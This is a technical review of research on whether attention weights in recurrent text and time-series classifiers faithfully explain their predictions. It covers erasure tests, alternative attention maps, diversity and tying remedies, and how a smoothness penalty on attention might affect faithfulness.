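Serrano and Smith's main models used bidirectional GRUs to classify documents, with a final attention layer over sentences. On Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions sorted by topic, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in 8.7% of documents where erasing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. The sentence with the highest weight was therefore usually more important than a random one. But on each of the four datasets, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their class after either erasure. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because the evidence is spread across sentences. For example,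 several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to reveal its topic.

They also erased states in order of importance until the class changed. A ranking that needs fewer erasures better identifies the states the decision depends on. Ranking by attention generally did better than a random order but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test documents. In each of the 16, it needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

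The encoder also affected these results. In the models that attended to words rather than sentences, the predicted class often changed only after Serrano and Smith had removed a large share of the words. It changed much sooner when they replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one that uses only a few neighbouring words. With no encoder, it changed sooner still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did.

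The formula above shows why erasing a single state would be an unfair test of smoothed attention. Suppose one model puts a weight of 0.5 on one position, and a penalised model spreads the same weight evenly over five. Erasing the top position moves the penalised model's context vector only a fifth as far, if the hidden states are otherwise comparable. A fairer test would erase enough positions to remove the same total weight from each model.

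### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the mechanism that computes them. Their search chose new weights for each input independently, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four tests that use the same kind of BiLSTM on six of the classification datasets.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with uniform attention. On 20 Newsgroups and AG News, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case, although its F1 score fell by only 0.009.

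Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested how much attention varies with the random seed alone, by training eight models with different seeds. On SST, attention stayed much the same. On the negative cases in the Diabetes data, it varied so widely that the alternative attention weights Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable. Madhyastha and Jain also found especially large differences between seeds on Diabetes. A comparison of penalised and unpenalised attention has to allow for this variation too.

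For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and gave them to a simple network that processes each word separately. This network had to use those weights but learned everything else. The table shows its F1 scores. The last row uses weights from the fourth test, in which they trained an LSTM to attend differently from the original.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
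|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that attention picks out informative words. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative even if the LSTM did not rely on it. The LSTM also processed the whole text before computing the weights, so they may carry context that the simple network could not otherwise use.

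The test would work well for smoothed attention. If the evidence lies in isolated words, smoothed weights make the simple network include irrelevant neighbouring words, which should lower its score.

The fourth test addresses the objection to Jain and Wallace directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model $a$ to match the predictions of an ordinary model $b$ while attending as differently as possible:

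$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the models' attention weights move apart, and $\mu$ controls how much KL counts. On each of the four remaining datasets, they found a model whose attention differed from the original's by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. Class probabilities moved by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and F1 scores stayed about the same.

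Such models therefore exist, but they are less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace found for individual inputs. On Diabetes, pushing the divergence up to 0.65 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. On SST, a divergence of 0.62 barely lowered F1. The altered weights were also poor guides for the simple network, except on Anemia, where they had moved less far from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training finds a meaningful relation between words and predictions. They also say their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of a model.

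This last experiment is the closest to smoothing because it also adds a term on the attention weights to the training loss. It shows that such a term can change an LSTM's attention substantially with no loss of accuracy. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) recounts how Pruthi and colleagues went further, adding a term that steered attention away from chosen words while the model stayed accurate. This could hide what the model relied on.

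### Why a second explanation does not refute the first

Suppose an input has three positions, and the hidden states at positions 1, 2 and 3 would, on their own, give output scores of 3, 2 and 1. With a linear output layer, the model's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. Attention weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that "existence does not entail exclusivity" applies here. If the model computed the first set of weights, its score came from positions 1 and 3, even though position 2 alone could have produced the same score.

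Long texts almost always have alternative attention weights that produce the same output. In a two-class classifier, the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one that makes them sum to one and one that keeps the score unchanged. An average IMDb review has 179 words, which leaves about 177 independent ways to vary the weights without affecting the output, as long as none becomes negative. A search that can adjust every weight separately should usually find an alternative.

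When a model's output is more complex, its attention weights have less freedom to change without affecting that output. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that shuffling the weights had little effect on classifiers of single texts, even when one word held more than 75% of the attention, but a much larger effect on translation and on tasks that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test to question answering and textual entailment. Entailment has only three classes, though, so the number of equations the weights must satisfy cannot be the whole reason.

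The alternatives do refute the stronger claim that the model gave this output because it attended to these positions rather than others. In the example, attending elsewhere would have made no difference to the output. Jain and Wallace draw this conclusion, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention does not explain how inputs lead to outputs if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "explanation" means a record of what the model combined or an account of what its output depended on.

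The weights are an incomplete record even in the first sense, because positions 1 and 3 in the example have equal weights but contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to the score.

Uniform weights also give a score of 2, but their total variation is 0, compared with 1 for the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Training with a smoothness penalty would therefore favour uniform attention without changing the prediction.

### How strongly the task resists smoothing

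Uniform weights minimize both smoothness penalties, so their effect on accuracy shows how much the task objective conflicts with a penalty. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this effect by training new models with uniform weights, while Tutek and Šnajder trained BiLSTMs with ordinary attention and then replaced the learned weights with uniform ones. The table combines their results, though the two sets of models differ slightly in size.

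| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, trained with uniform attention | Drop when trained with uniform attention | Drop when uniform weights replace learned ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
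| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

A smoothness penalty acts during training, when the rest of the network can adapt to it, so the relevant measure is how much performance drops when a model is trained with uniform weights. On every dataset, this drop is much smaller than the drop from making a trained model's weights uniform. The Diabetes classifier becomes useless when its learned weights are replaced with uniform ones, but a new classifier trained with uniform weights recovers most of the performance. A large drop from replacing a trained model's weights therefore does not mean that the task would have prevented a penalty from flattening them.

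A simple ratio gives the penalty strength at which flattening starts to pay. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the increase in average prediction error, on the training data, when the network uses uniform attention. Let $\bar\Omega$ be the average total variation of the unpenalised model's weights. The uniform model has the lower total loss whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta\ell}{\bar\Omega}$$

If uniform attention raises cross-entropy by 0.02 and the original weights have a total variation of 1, uniform attention has a lower total loss than the original weights once the penalty strength exceeds 0.02, a fifth of the strength that Zeng and colleagues used for temporal attention. Training may still reach partly smoothed weights with an even lower loss. But if the increase in cross-entropy, $\Delta\ell$, is close to zero, even a weak penalty can flatten the weights.

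Retained accuracy is better evidence of selective attention on Diabetes than on AG News. On AG News, a penalised model could have completely flat attention and lose only 0.004 in F1, so an unchanged score would not show whether the map is faithful or even informative. On Diabetes, uniform attention lowers the score by 0.069, so a penalised model that still scored 0.775 would probably still be attending selectively. Testing whether its weights are faithful would also require an erasure test, since the task can favour selective attention without making each weight match its position's effect. Diabetes is the dataset where attention matters most, but the task appears to depend on a few telltale words, which makes the assumption that evidence forms continuous regions least convincing there.

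For motion sensors, a baseline LSTM that weights all its hidden states equally is missing. Zeng and colleagues compared their model with an LSTM without attention instead, so averaging the hidden states could still account for the gain in accuracy.

Attention can also become flat without any penalty. *Persistence pays off* (2018) discusses a recurrent language model that performed well although its attention was nearly uniform. The paper suggests that the LSTM's gates had already kept the important information across many hidden states, so a plain average could retrieve it. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, one common attention function always became uniform with their software's default starting values but became selective with larger ones. A researcher who measured only the penalised model could easily credit the penalty with smoothness that would have appeared without it.

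Attention seems to matter even less as LSTM layers are added. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights with uniform ones in networks of one, two and three layers. On IMDb, F1 fell by 0.100, 0.031 and 0.012, although all three networks were about equally accurate with learned attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the drop went from 0.098 to 0.009 and then to zero. Since the learned weights had so little effect on F1 in the deepest networks, a penalty could probably have smoothed them without lowering it much.

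*Why Attention Fails* (2025) applied the same baseline to a newer model that is not recurrent. It replaced the attention in PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting time series, with a plain average. On one standard dataset, the mean squared error fell slightly, from 0.404 to 0.392.

### Recent tests and gradient-weighted attention

Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side and cites a 2022 survey for the view that the value of attention depends heavily on the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats that the same model output can come from different attention weights. A review for anaesthetists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warns against concluding that a moment in a brain recording caused a prediction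 just because it received a high weight. It still considers attention useful for physiological signals when the overall pattern of attention matches known physiology.

Some recent experiments support the faithfulness of raw attention weights, those the model itself computes. *SpikCTU* (2026) describes a recurrent network for spoken commands whose units communicate in brief pulses. Hiding the stretches of time with the highest attention reduced accuracy much more than hiding random stretches or those with the lowest attention. Because it includes a random baseline, this comparison shows that attention in a recurrent model can identify parts of the input that matter. *CVTA* (2026) applies Serrano and Smith's method to a model for irregular medical time series. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero raised the mean squared error by 0.042, which the paper presents as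 evidence of faithfulness. The increase shows that the model uses those variables, but removing any three might also raise the error, so the result needs a random baseline.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared raw attention with many other explanation methods on five intensive-care models, mostly transformers. The paper's own method, which groups a model's internal activity into patterns of limited duration, had the highest erasure score on four of the five models. The main test replaced each erased reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. This keeps the data realistic, but in a slowly changing signal the replacement may be almost identical to the original.

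The most relevant recent comparison for recurrent models is by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They used hospital records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent model (StageNet), the same model with an added attention layer (StageAttn) and a transformer. They scored six explanation methods on about 1,000 patients per task by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency.

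Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful guide "when leveraged properly". They base this conclusion on a technique by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that weights attention maps by their gradients. Raw attention was not among the six methods they tested. Gradient-weighted attention beat random explanations in all six combinations of task and attention model, and beat integrated gradients in four. It was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Half of the combinations involve the transformer, so the evidence for recurrent networks comes from StageAttn on three tasks.

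Fan and colleagues also suggest that adding attention to a recurrent model does not have to reduce its accuracy. StageAttn predicted death and length of stay about as well as StageNet. For ketoacidosis, its area under the precision–recall curve was almost the same, but its F1 score was 0.057, compared with 0.168 for StageNet.

The difference between raw and gradient-weighted attention is easy to see in a model with one attention layer. If the output score is $s = w^\top z$, then

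$$\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_t} = \alpha_t\, w^\top h_t$$

The product is what position $t$ contributes to the score, whereas the raw weight leaves out the hidden state. In the earlier example, the product is 1.5 for one position and 0.5 for the other, although their weights are equal. Serrano and Smith had tried the same product in 2019, and erasing positions in order of the product often changed a model's decision with fewer erasures than erasing them in order of raw attention.

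A smoothness penalty applies only to the raw weights $\alpha_t$. In the same example, uniform weights give contributions of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so the gradient-weighted map differs across positions even though the raw map is flat. If the hidden states change abruptly, the gradient-weighted map can be jagged even when the raw weights are smooth. The good results for gradient-weighted attention therefore do not support treating a smoothed heat map of raw weights as faithful. Researchers who add a smoothness penalty would need to score both maps, because the penalty may improve only one of them.

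## Why neighbouring hidden states make attention weights ambiguous

Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could leave a classifier's output almost unchanged. Such weights are easy to find when hidden states are similar, because moving weight between two similar vectors hardly changes their weighted sum. Neighbouring positions in an LSTM often have similar hidden states, and a smoothness penalty evens out the weights at these positions.

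### How far the context vector moves

Suppose each attention weight $\alpha_t$ changes by $\delta_t$. The weights sum to one before and after, so the changes sum to zero. Subtracting the same fixed vector $m$ from every hidden state therefore makes no difference to the change in the context vector:

$$\Delta z = \sum_t \delta_t h_t = \sum_t \delta_t (h_t - m), \qquad \lVert \Delta z \rVert \le \sum_t |\delta_t|\,\lVert h_t - m \rVert$$

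If several hidden states lie close together, even large shifts of attention weight among them barely change the context vector $z$. For example, moving 0.3 of the weight from one hidden state to a neighbour 0.05 away shifts $z$ by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the output score is $w^\top z$ and $w$ has length 5, the score changes by at most 0.075, which in a two-class model changes the probability by at most 0.019.

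Changing the attention weights by $\delta_t$ changes the output score by $\sum_t \delta_t\, w^\top h_t$. Two hidden states are therefore interchangeable for the prediction whenever $w^\top h_t$ is the same for both, even if they differ greatly in other directions.

This freedom lets a smoothness penalty spread out the attention weights. Suppose five consecutive hidden states, none near either end of the sequence, lie on a straight line, each 0.05 further along than the one before, and all the attention is on the first. Spreading the weight evenly over the five moves the context vector by 0.1 and the score by at most 0.5. If the model was 90% confident in the correct class, its confidence falls to 84.5% at worst, and cross-entropy rises by 0.063. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the same change lowers the total variation penalty by 0.16, which is more than the rise in cross-entropy, so training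 favours the even weights. If all the attention had been on the middle state, spreading it evenly would not have moved the context vector, because the states on either side balance out.

The prediction thus constrains the total weight on a group of similar states much more than it constrains how that weight is divided within the group. This is a reasonable argument for smoothing, because a spike within such a group suggests a precision that the model does not have, while a plateau does not. But the penalty does not take into account where the group ends, so training will extend the plateau to less similar states if this reduces the penalty more than it increases the prediction loss. Summing the weights within each group before drawing the heat map would remove the false precision without retraining the model.

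The LSTM's memory equation shows why neighbours are often alike. Subtracting the previous memory from both sides gives

$$c_t - c_{t-1} = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t - (1 - f_t) \odot c_{t-1}$$

With a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.05, a memory entry between −1 and 1 can change by at most 0.1 in one step. The hidden state can still jump if the output gate opens or closes suddenly, but this is less likely with a slowly changing sensor signal, because successive inputs are nearly the same.

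### A weight on a hidden state is not a weight on an input

Even if the weights on the hidden states were fully determined, they would not show how much each input contributed, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledged for their sensor model. That contribution is easiest to calculate in a simpler network. *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) describes a gated recurrent network whose hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. If $g_{tk}$ is the weight of input $k$ in hidden state $t$, the context vector becomes

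$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t \sum_{k \le t} g_{tk} \odot W x_k = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{t \ge k} \alpha_t\, g_{tk} \Big) \odot W x_k$$

The bracket on the right is the weight that input $k$ actually receives. It combines the attention on every hidden state from $k$ onwards.

Suppose the forget gate is always 0.9 and the input gate always 0.1, so that $g_{tk} = 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,t-k}$. If all the attention is on hidden state 50, input 50 receives a weight of 0.10, input 49 receives 0.09, and earlier inputs receive progressively less. The most jagged possible attention map over hidden states therefore corresponds to a smooth one over inputs.

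If attention is spread evenly over hidden states 46 to 50, input 46 receives a weight of 0.082 and input 50 only 0.020, although the heat map shades both equally. About 73% of the weight falls on inputs before position 46, outside the highlighted region. The penalty has produced a clear block, but its boundaries are wrong for showing which inputs mattered. Input weights are harder to calculate in an LSTM, because the previous hidden state also affects the gates and the candidate.

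Attention can also depend more on position than on content. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) splits each hidden state into a temporal component, which reflects position in the sequence, and an input component. In the tasks it studies, the temporal component affects attention more when the average attention pattern closely resembles the pattern on a single input. Comparing a smoothed map with the average map over many inputs would therefore show whether the smoothed map depends much on the particular input.

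When each timestep contains several variables, an ordinary LSTM's hidden states mix the variables as well as the timesteps. Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, argue that attention over these mixed states is a biased measure of a variable's importance. They give each variable its own hidden state and apply attention first over time and then over variables. In one version, each variable in effect has its own LSTM, while in the other, the gates use all the variables, so one variable can still affect another's hidden state. Both versions make it clearer which variable a weight refers to, but each state still accumulates its variable's past.

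### Spreading the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are and then trained networks to make them less so. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} h_s$$

Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction. For $T$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt{T}$, so short texts have a higher baseline. Across tasks including sentiment classification, textual entailment and question answering, the conicity of ordinary LSTMs ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions.

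A cosine of 0.77 is an angle of about 40 degrees and 0.43 is an angle of about 65, which are wide angles for what Mohankumar and colleagues describe as a narrow cone. Conicity is an imperfect measure of how freely attention can change. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, yet moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other shifts the context vector by 0.6. The large component they share raises their conicity but cancels out of $\Delta z$. Conicity also doesn't compare neighbouring states specifically, and that comparison would be more relevant to a smoothness penalty.

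They tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. If $\hat{h}_t$ is the ordinary hidden state and $p_t$ is the sum of the earlier states, then

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^\top p_t}{p_t^\top p_t}\, p_t$$

The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary LSTM equations but adds conicity, multiplied by a coefficient between 0.1 and 0.5, to the training loss. The table gives some of the results and the accuracy of an attention model that processes each word separately.

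| Dataset | Accuracy (%), ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, orthogonal | Accuracy, word by word | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| IMDb | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
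| Textual entailment | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| CNN news questions | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Diversity training usually reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but by almost five on the CNN questions. On SST and IMDb, the modified LSTMs do about as well as the word-by-word model, so their attention may be easier to interpret there partly because they have lost most of the benefit of context. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the diversity LSTM is far more accurate than the word-by-word model on Yelp, Diabetes and the CNN questions.

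When Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention, the modified networks changed their decisions much sooner than ordinary LSTMs on several datasets. The exceptions were paraphrase detection, where the decision changed late because the task requires most of the sentence, and question answering, where the ordinary LSTM already changed its decision quickly. Shuffling the weights also changed the output far more in the modified networks. This result follows almost directly from the formula for $\Delta z$, because any change in the weights has more effect when the states are further apart. The shuffling test shows that the weights matter to the output, whereas the erasure test provides evidence that they rank the states usefully.

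Attention also agreed better with gradients. The Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores and not just their order, rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.19 to 0.58 on paraphrase detection. The reported average increase is 65%, largely because two tasks started with very low values, while the median increase is about 31%. On textual entailment, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 with integrated gradients.

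On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM placed 28.6% of its attention on punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the text. Diversity training cut the attention share to 3.1%. A high weight on a full stop looks absurd if it measures the importance of the full stop itself, but it may be faithful if the hidden state there summarises the sentence. The diversity LSTM's attention map is more plausible because its hidden states seem to summarise the sentence less.

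Mohankumar and colleagues also asked 15 computer science graduates which of two heat maps better explained a prediction. They used 200 examples from each of four datasets and took the majority vote of three raters on each example. The raters preferred the diversity LSTM's map in 72.3% of examples for Yelp, 62.2% for entailment, 88.4% for paraphrases and 99.0% for a simple question-answering task. These ratings measure plausibility, and on entailment the raters preferred the map from the model whose attention agreed less with gradients.

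### Tying hidden states to their inputs

Tutek and Šnajder addressed the mismatch between hidden states and inputs more directly. They argue that a classifier has no reason to keep information about each word once it can predict the label, so its hidden states drift away from the words at their positions. One remedy, tying, adds the average squared distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and its word embedding $x_t$, the vector that represents the word, to the loss:

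$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the strength of the tie. Another remedy is to hide 15% of the words at random and train the network to reconstruct them as well as classify the text. The table shows F1 scores for BiLSTMs, averaged over five runs. The brackets show the drop in F1 after shuffling the trained attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Tying | Word reconstruction |
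|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.842 (0.050) | 0.835 (0.180) | 0.828 (0.156) |
| AG News | 0.959 (0.039) | 0.950 (0.146) | 0.952 (0.066) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.909 (0.141) | 0.914 (0.432) | 0.915 (0.660) |
| IMDb | 0.883 (0.134) | 0.871 (0.433) | 0.875 (0.265) |
| Anemia | 0.924 (0.224) | 0.913 (0.276) | 0.897 (0.377) |

Both methods made predictions depend much more on the weights and changed accuracy only slightly. To check that the hidden states also retained more about their inputs, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. For frequent words in SST, it rose from 2.32 in the ordinary model to 4.87 with tying and 3.66 with word reconstruction.

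Their most direct evidence of ambiguity comes from giving one hidden state all the attention and recording the prediction. On AG News, the ordinary model's hidden states gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, counting only texts the model classified correctly. Almost any word's hidden state could therefore stand in for the whole text. Tying lowered the average to 0.615, closer to the neutral 0.5. On SST, tying lowered it from 0.712 to 0.586. This test is more useful than conicity for studying a smoothness penalty because it measures $w^\top h_t$, the part of each state that affects the output.

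In *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, Tutek (2022) tested the same approach on plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with one to three layers. On average, it reduced the F1 score under altered attention by a further 0.14. It also raised the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by 0.07. Tying increased mutual information consistently, but word reconstruction did not.

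Tutek and Šnajder treat this greater sensitivity as a sign of interpretability, since fewer alternative maps fit the same prediction, but they acknowledge that it is not sufficient. They define the words relevant to a decision as those a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Scaling attention by word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a second factor to the weighted sum:

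$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t\, u_t\, h_t$$

The number $u_t$ depends only on which word is at position $t$, not on its context. In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries. This is meant to give the context vector some information about the words themselves.

They tested faithfulness by removing words from the input. The table gives LSTM results averaged over five datasets and two attention functions, with the range across the three versions of the method.

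| Ranking of words | Decisions changed by removing the top word, ordinary | With word scaling | Share of words removed before the decision changes, ordinary | With word scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 6.2% | 4.8–5.1% | 0.56 | 0.48–0.52 |
| Attention × its gradient | 8.3% | 12.8–13.6% | 0.44 | 0.16–0.20 |

The improvement is large for attention multiplied by its gradient. Raw attention improves slightly on one measure and does worse on the other. This may be because, with a linear output score, position $t$ now contributes $\alpha_t u_t\, w^\top h_t$. Multiplying attention by its gradient recovers this product, whereas the raw weight now leaves out two factors, $u_t$ and $w^\top h_t$, instead of one.

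Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking beat word omission, integrated gradients and another gradient method in 40 of 50 cases. However, those methods were applied to models without word scaling, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the explanations from differences between the models.

### Changing the states and changing the weights

These remedies change what the attention weights refer to or multiply, while a smoothness penalty changes the weights themselves. Diversity training makes the prediction error rise more when weight moves from one state to another, so the error determines the weights more precisely. A smoothness penalty shifts weight between states where doing so raises the error only slightly.

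The remedies may not transfer easily from text to sensor data. Neighbouring words usually have different embeddings, so tying hidden states to the embeddings keeps the states distinct. Neighbouring sensor readings are often almost identical, and tying hidden states to them would keep the states almost identical. Each weight would then correspond more clearly to its own input, but the network could still shift weight between neighbours with little effect on its prediction. Diversity training could force the states apart, though the network might do this by encoding each reading's position rather than anything useful for the prediction.

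With word scaling, a penalty on $\alpha_t$ does not constrain $u_t$, so the heat map could be smooth while the product $\alpha_t u_t$ still varies sharply from one position to the next. If the network can compensate for a smoothed weight by changing $u_t$, the penalty only moves the selectivity into $u_t$, which the heat map does not show.

Combining diversity training with a smoothness penalty would be more informative than using either alone. If attention stayed smooth and accuracy stayed high even though neighbouring states affected the output differently, the smoothness would be harder to dismiss as an arbitrary choice among attention maps that produce nearly the same output.

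A smoothness penalty could itself change how similar neighbouring states are. Leaving aside the paths through the attention scores and later hidden states, the prediction error sends each state the gradient

$$\alpha_t \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

When attention spikes at one position, only that state receives a substantial push. If attention is instead spread evenly over five positions, all five states receive the same push, which could make them more alike. This would add to the pressure towards similarity that the penalty already exerts through the scoring function. As the states became more similar, redistributing weight among them would have even less effect on the model's output.

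The penalty could instead make neighbouring hidden states more distinct in their effect on the output. If it forces weight onto a position with no evidence, the network can reduce that position's effect by learning a hidden state there with $w^\top h_t$ close to zero, while its informative neighbours keep large values. The raw attention map would then highlight a position that contributes almost nothing.

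No one has tested which of these effects dominates in trained networks. A researcher could do so by comparing the distances between neighbouring states, and the differences in $w^\top h_t$, across several models trained with and without the penalty. The researcher should divide the distances by the average distance between random pairs of states, because otherwise shrinking every hidden state would look like greater similarity between neighbours.

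### Why gradients favour late timesteps

Comparing attention with gradients would seem to avoid these ambiguities, since gradients refer to the inputs. In recurrent networks, however, they have a bias of their own. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that gradient importance tends to fade for early inputs. If a plain LSTM predicts from its last hidden state $h_T$, the chain rule gives

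$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T} \Big( \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} \Big) \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

where $S$ is the output score. The further back the input, the more factors the product contains. Ismail and colleagues approximate each factor by $o_i \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_i) \odot f_i$, which is always less than 1. This overstates the decay along the LSTM's direct memory path, where the output gate and the tanh term enter only once, at the end, and only the forget gates multiply at every step. Even so, forget gates of 0.9 leave only 0.5% of the gradient after 50 steps. Gates of 0.99 leave 61%, so the severity depends on what the network has learned.

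A small gradient may be correct, because the network may have forgotten the input. Ismail and colleagues created sequences of 100 timesteps in which a block of raised or lowered values determined the class and everything else was noise. When the block was in the first 30 steps, gradients from a plain LSTM gave it no importance, but the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate, close to chance, so it had not learned to use the block. A block in the middle is a fairer test of the gradients, because the LSTM was 98.6% accurate on those sequences. The overlap between its gradient map and the block, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.000.

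Their brain-scan experiment provides stronger evidence. The task was to identify what a person was doing from a recording that ended with a period of rest. Models trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, but when features were ranked by the LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top tenth came from that period. Removing those top features reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the features identified from a different network's gradients reduced it by 6%. The LSTM therefore used information that its own gradients did not reveal.

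An alternative network applied attention to the current and earlier inputs before they entered the LSTM, which gives every input a short path to the output. Ordinary attention over hidden states also helps, because gradients can reach every attended state directly. In the synthetic tests, an LSTM with this self-attention showed no late bias. Its overlap scores were 0.048, 0.048 and 0.045 for early, middle and late blocks, with perfect accuracy each time. Networks with attention on the inputs scored between 0.103 and 0.124 on the same three datasets.

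The bias toward late timesteps can return when attention concentrates on the last few hidden states, since early inputs then affect the output mainly through the recurrence. A smoothness penalty could encourage this concentration, because total variation is lower for a plateau of attention weights that touches the end of the sequence. Such a plateau could agree well with gradients simply because both favour late timesteps.

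*Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (Ismail, 2022) uses a benchmark that avoids some of these problems. Its data are synthetic, so the informative features are known. It replaces erased values with new draws from the original noise process, which keeps the altered inputs realistic. It also removes features until they account for a set share of the total importance, rather than a fixed number of features. The same design could test smoothed attention with the evidence placed early, in the middle and late in the sequence, to distinguish a real gain in faithfulness from a shared bias towards the end of the sequence.

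## Studies that measure smoothness and faithfulness together

No published study appears to have directly tested how a smoothness penalty affects faithfulness in recurrent models. This would require training LSTMs or GRUs with and without a penalty on adjacent attention weights, confirming that the penalty smoothed the weights, and measuring faithfulness in both groups. Existing studies of recurrent models with a smoothness penalty report only accuracy scores and example plots, while those that test faithfulness in recurrent models use other interventions or none.

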